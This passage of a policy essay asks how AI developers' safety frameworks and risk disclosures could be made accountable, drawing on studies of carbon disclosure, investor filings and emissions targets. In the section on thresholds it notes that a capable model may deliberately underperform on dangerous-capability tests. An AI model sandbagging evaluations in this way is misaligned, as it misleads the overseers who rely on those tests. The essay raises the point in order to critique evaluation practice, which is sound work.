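A 2013 British law provides better evidence of cause and effect. It required listed companies incorporated in the UK to state their total greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports, but not to cut those emissions. *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance* (Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2021) compared 24 of these companies with 104 listed companies elsewhere in Europe between 2009 and 2018.

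The study used a difference-in-differences design, which subtracts the change in emissions at the European companies from the change at the British companies. It estimated that the British companies cut emissions by about 8 per cent relative to the European ones, with no significant change in gross margins. The emissions data came from the EU's carbon market, where outside verifiers checked them in the same way before and after the law.

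The size of the effect is uncertain. An earlier version of the paper by Downar and colleagues estimated a reduction of 14 to 18 per cent, and Jouvenot and Krueger (2019), in *Mandatory Corporate Carbon Disclosure*, estimated about 16 per cent for the same law using different data. All three estimates show a reduction, though.

The British law revealed little new information about the emissions in the study. Companies already had to report them to a public register, but separately for each factory or other site, so a reader had to work out who owned each site and add up the figures. Downar and colleagues argue that putting the total in the annual report made it easier for customers, employees and investors to put pressure on the company. By the same reasoning, an AI developer might behave differently if it had to publish a one-page list of the tests it had promised and when it ran each one,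 even if readers could already piece that together from its system cards.

The comparison is limited because companies have an agreed method for adding up tonnes of carbon dioxide, but there is no agreed method for measuring the chance that a model helps somebody build a weapon. The law also required figures on past conduct, so the comparison doesn't show that companies with more specific plans for the future behave better.

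### Which AI harms appear in companies' filings?

*Whose Risks Count?*, published in November 2026, compares what companies told investors about AI risks with what later went wrong. The researchers collected 18,229 filings by 328 companies and 9,001 incidents from three public databases. For 1,901 of the incidents, a company involved had filed reports both before and after the incident. They sorted the incidents and the warnings in the filings into the same 24 kinds of risk and checked whether the two matched.

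| Did the company disclose this kind of risk? | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after the incident | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only afterwards | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only beforehand | 7 | 0.4% |
| Never | 950 | 50.0% |

The companies disclosed the relevant risk for 67 per cent of system failures, such as a chatbot giving false information, but for only 2 per cent of harms to society, such as disinformation or damage to the press. In November 2024, for example, Alphabet's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, a kind of risk that the company's filings had warned of. The same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60 to 80 per cent, a kind of harm that Alphabet's filings did not mention.

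These figures favour the companies, because the study counted even a general sentence about a company's AI as disclosure if it covered the right kind of risk. They therefore show whether companies mention risks, but give little indication of how specific those mentions are. Mentions have become more common, and the share of incidents with no matching disclosure fell from 68 per cent in 2022 to 26 per cent in the first half of 2026. But companies rarely wrote about the incidents themselves. They revised a warning to refer to the incident in only 1 per cent of cases, and fewer than 2 per cent of incidents were reported by the companies.

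Given the experience with cybersecurity, the rise in mentions is not very reassuring. Companies may be learning which risks to list without doing more about them. The study doesn't measure what companies did to prevent the incidents, so we can't tell from it whether this is happening.

### Who can make vagueness expensive?

The researchers argue that companies disclose a risk in their filings when somebody can make them pay for the harm. People who suffer discrimination or a loss of privacy can complain or sue, and companies disclosed the relevant risk for roughly 40 per cent of those incidents. Hardly anybody has a personal claim when an algorithm weakens a country's press. Fraud also fits the pattern. Companies failed to disclose the risk in 42 per cent of fraud cases. In many of these, scammers had reached the victims through a platform, and American law largely shields platforms from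 liability for what others post.

This is an interpretation, since the study observed disclosures and not costs, but it fits what companies did after incidents. Meta shut down Facebook's face recognition eight months after a court approved a $650 million privacy settlement. The robotaxi company Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless cars after an accident in October 2023. The researchers attribute such changes to pressure from courts, regulators or the press rather than to disclosure itself.

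Investors can also apply pressure, but they mostly care about losses to the company. Bingler and colleagues found that companies targeted by Climate Action 100+, a group of investors that presses large polluters to change, made clearer promises, with a cheap talk index about 4 to 6 percentage points lower than that of similar companies. Companies that had publicly endorsed a voluntary set of climate reporting recommendations had an index about 3 to 4 points higher.

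Public authorities are the obvious candidates to punish developers when the harm falls on everybody. *Whose Risks Count?* notes that the British regulator Ofcom can fine online services up to 10 per cent of their qualifying worldwide revenue. For a company with $20 billion in qualifying revenue, the maximum would be $2 billion, or 2,000 times the maximum fine for one violation of California's SB 53. AI safety institutes can test models but can't fine anybody. Few people can therefore punish a developer for having a framework that is vague about catastrophic risks, even though those risks threaten almost everyone.

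### Would companies just write to the rubric?

If raters publish their criteria, companies can write whatever earns points. A developer could spend an afternoon adding an officer's title and a date to every clause. *Demystifying Cheap Sustainability* (2026) describes a simple model in which claims cost nothing, so companies can't communicate credibly because good and bad ones have the same reason to make a claim.

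The cybersecurity and climate studies show that this is a serious danger. *Discourse vs emissions* (2025), which used language models to score the climate reports of 828 American companies for commitment and specificity, warns that imitation and symbolic reporting often make such reports less useful. But there is little sign so far that AI developers are writing to please raters. Zhu found that when companies changed existing commitments, they mostly weakened or removed them, which they would be unlikely to do if they were seeking higher scores.

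Some points are also harder to earn dishonestly than others. Naming an office is easy, but if a company promises to publish test results within 30 days, critics can check whether it does, and the state can enforce the promise under SB 53. Even a company that made the promise only to impress raters would have to keep it or risk exposure, so a rater worried about gaming should give more weight to the test element.

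That protection disappears if nobody checks whether the promises are kept. Jiang, Kim and Lu followed 1,041 companies whose emissions targets were due in 2020 (*Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, 2025). The targets were dated and measurable, so they would score well for concreteness, yet 88 companies missed them and another 320 stopped mentioning them. The companies' press coverage and environmental scores had improved when they first announced the targets. But the media covered only three of the 88 failures, and neither share prices nor environmental scores changed significantly afterwards.

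### Do exact thresholds suggest knowledge that nobody has?

A precise threshold can be misleading if the test behind it is poor. Collman, Rogero and Brewer argue this about five frameworks published between December 2023 and March 2025 in their paper *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, and believe that building superintelligence with today's understanding would most likely end in disaster.

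Collman and colleagues give the example of Anthropic's statement that "a Capability Threshold tells us when we need to upgrade our protections". A threshold could do this only if Anthropic knew almost for certain whether a model had reached it. In practice, a test shows only the minimum a model can do, because users may later find better ways to draw out its abilities and a capable model may deliberately underperform. Collman and colleagues also object that companies set thresholds only for the dangers they can foresee.

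An invented example shows how much a clear rule can hide. Suppose that one in five new models has a dangerous ability, and that a test catches 90 per cent of those models and never raises a false alarm. The chance that a model which passes is dangerous anyway is

(0.2 × 0.1)/(0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) = 0.024

If the test catches only 60 per cent of them, the chance is

(0.2 × 0.4)/(0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8) = 0.091

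The company could announce in both cases that its model was below the threshold, although the danger is nearly four times as great in the second. The five-element scale would also give both rules the same score.

Pass marks on real tests can be less exact than they look. On one biology test, Astra scored well below the pass mark, but above it when OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers.

Collman and colleagues want companies to give numbers for the total risk, the chance that tests miss a dangerous ability, the reliability of the safeguards, and the risk that remains. They point out that NASA often publishes its estimates of the likelihood of catastrophic failure, along with the level at which it would stop. Such numbers were still largely missing in late 2025, when Stelling and colleagues found that no company published probability or severity scores for its risk scenarios.

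A company's estimate could also create false confidence. There is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a rate, and a company that wants to continue has a motive to choose a low figure. Collman and colleagues reply that even a guess can be useful, because other people can criticise it and the company can update it. That is persuasive if the company gives a range and explains how it arrived at it. An unexplained figure of "2 per cent" might give people the same false reassurance as a bare threshold.

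### Checking what companies did

Companies could start by stating the uncertainty beside each threshold. OpenAI, for example, could say what share of dangerous models it expects a test to miss and how it estimated that share. The rule would still be clear enough to enforce, and readers would know how far to trust a pass.

Audits of conduct would address a different weakness, the gap between what a company's plan says and what the company does. *Whose Risks Count?* cites two encouraging cases. Injuries at American mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial reports, and AI companies narrowed the differences in their systems' error rates between groups of people after an independent audit published them. Both disclosures covered results rather than intentions. An auditor of an AI developer could similarly pick twenty promised tests at random and publish how many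 the company had run on time.

Raters could also score old promises when they fall due. They would have to include the promises that companies quietly dropped, as the emissions targets show. If all 633 companies that neither missed nor abandoned their targets in fact met them, the success rate without the abandoned targets is

633/(633 + 88) = 88 per cent

With them, it is

633/1,041 = 61 per cent

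For AI developers, the record would need a category for promises that outsiders can't check. It would list NAVER's goal of quarterly evaluations as dropped, but might have to list as unknown whether the company met the goal before dropping it.
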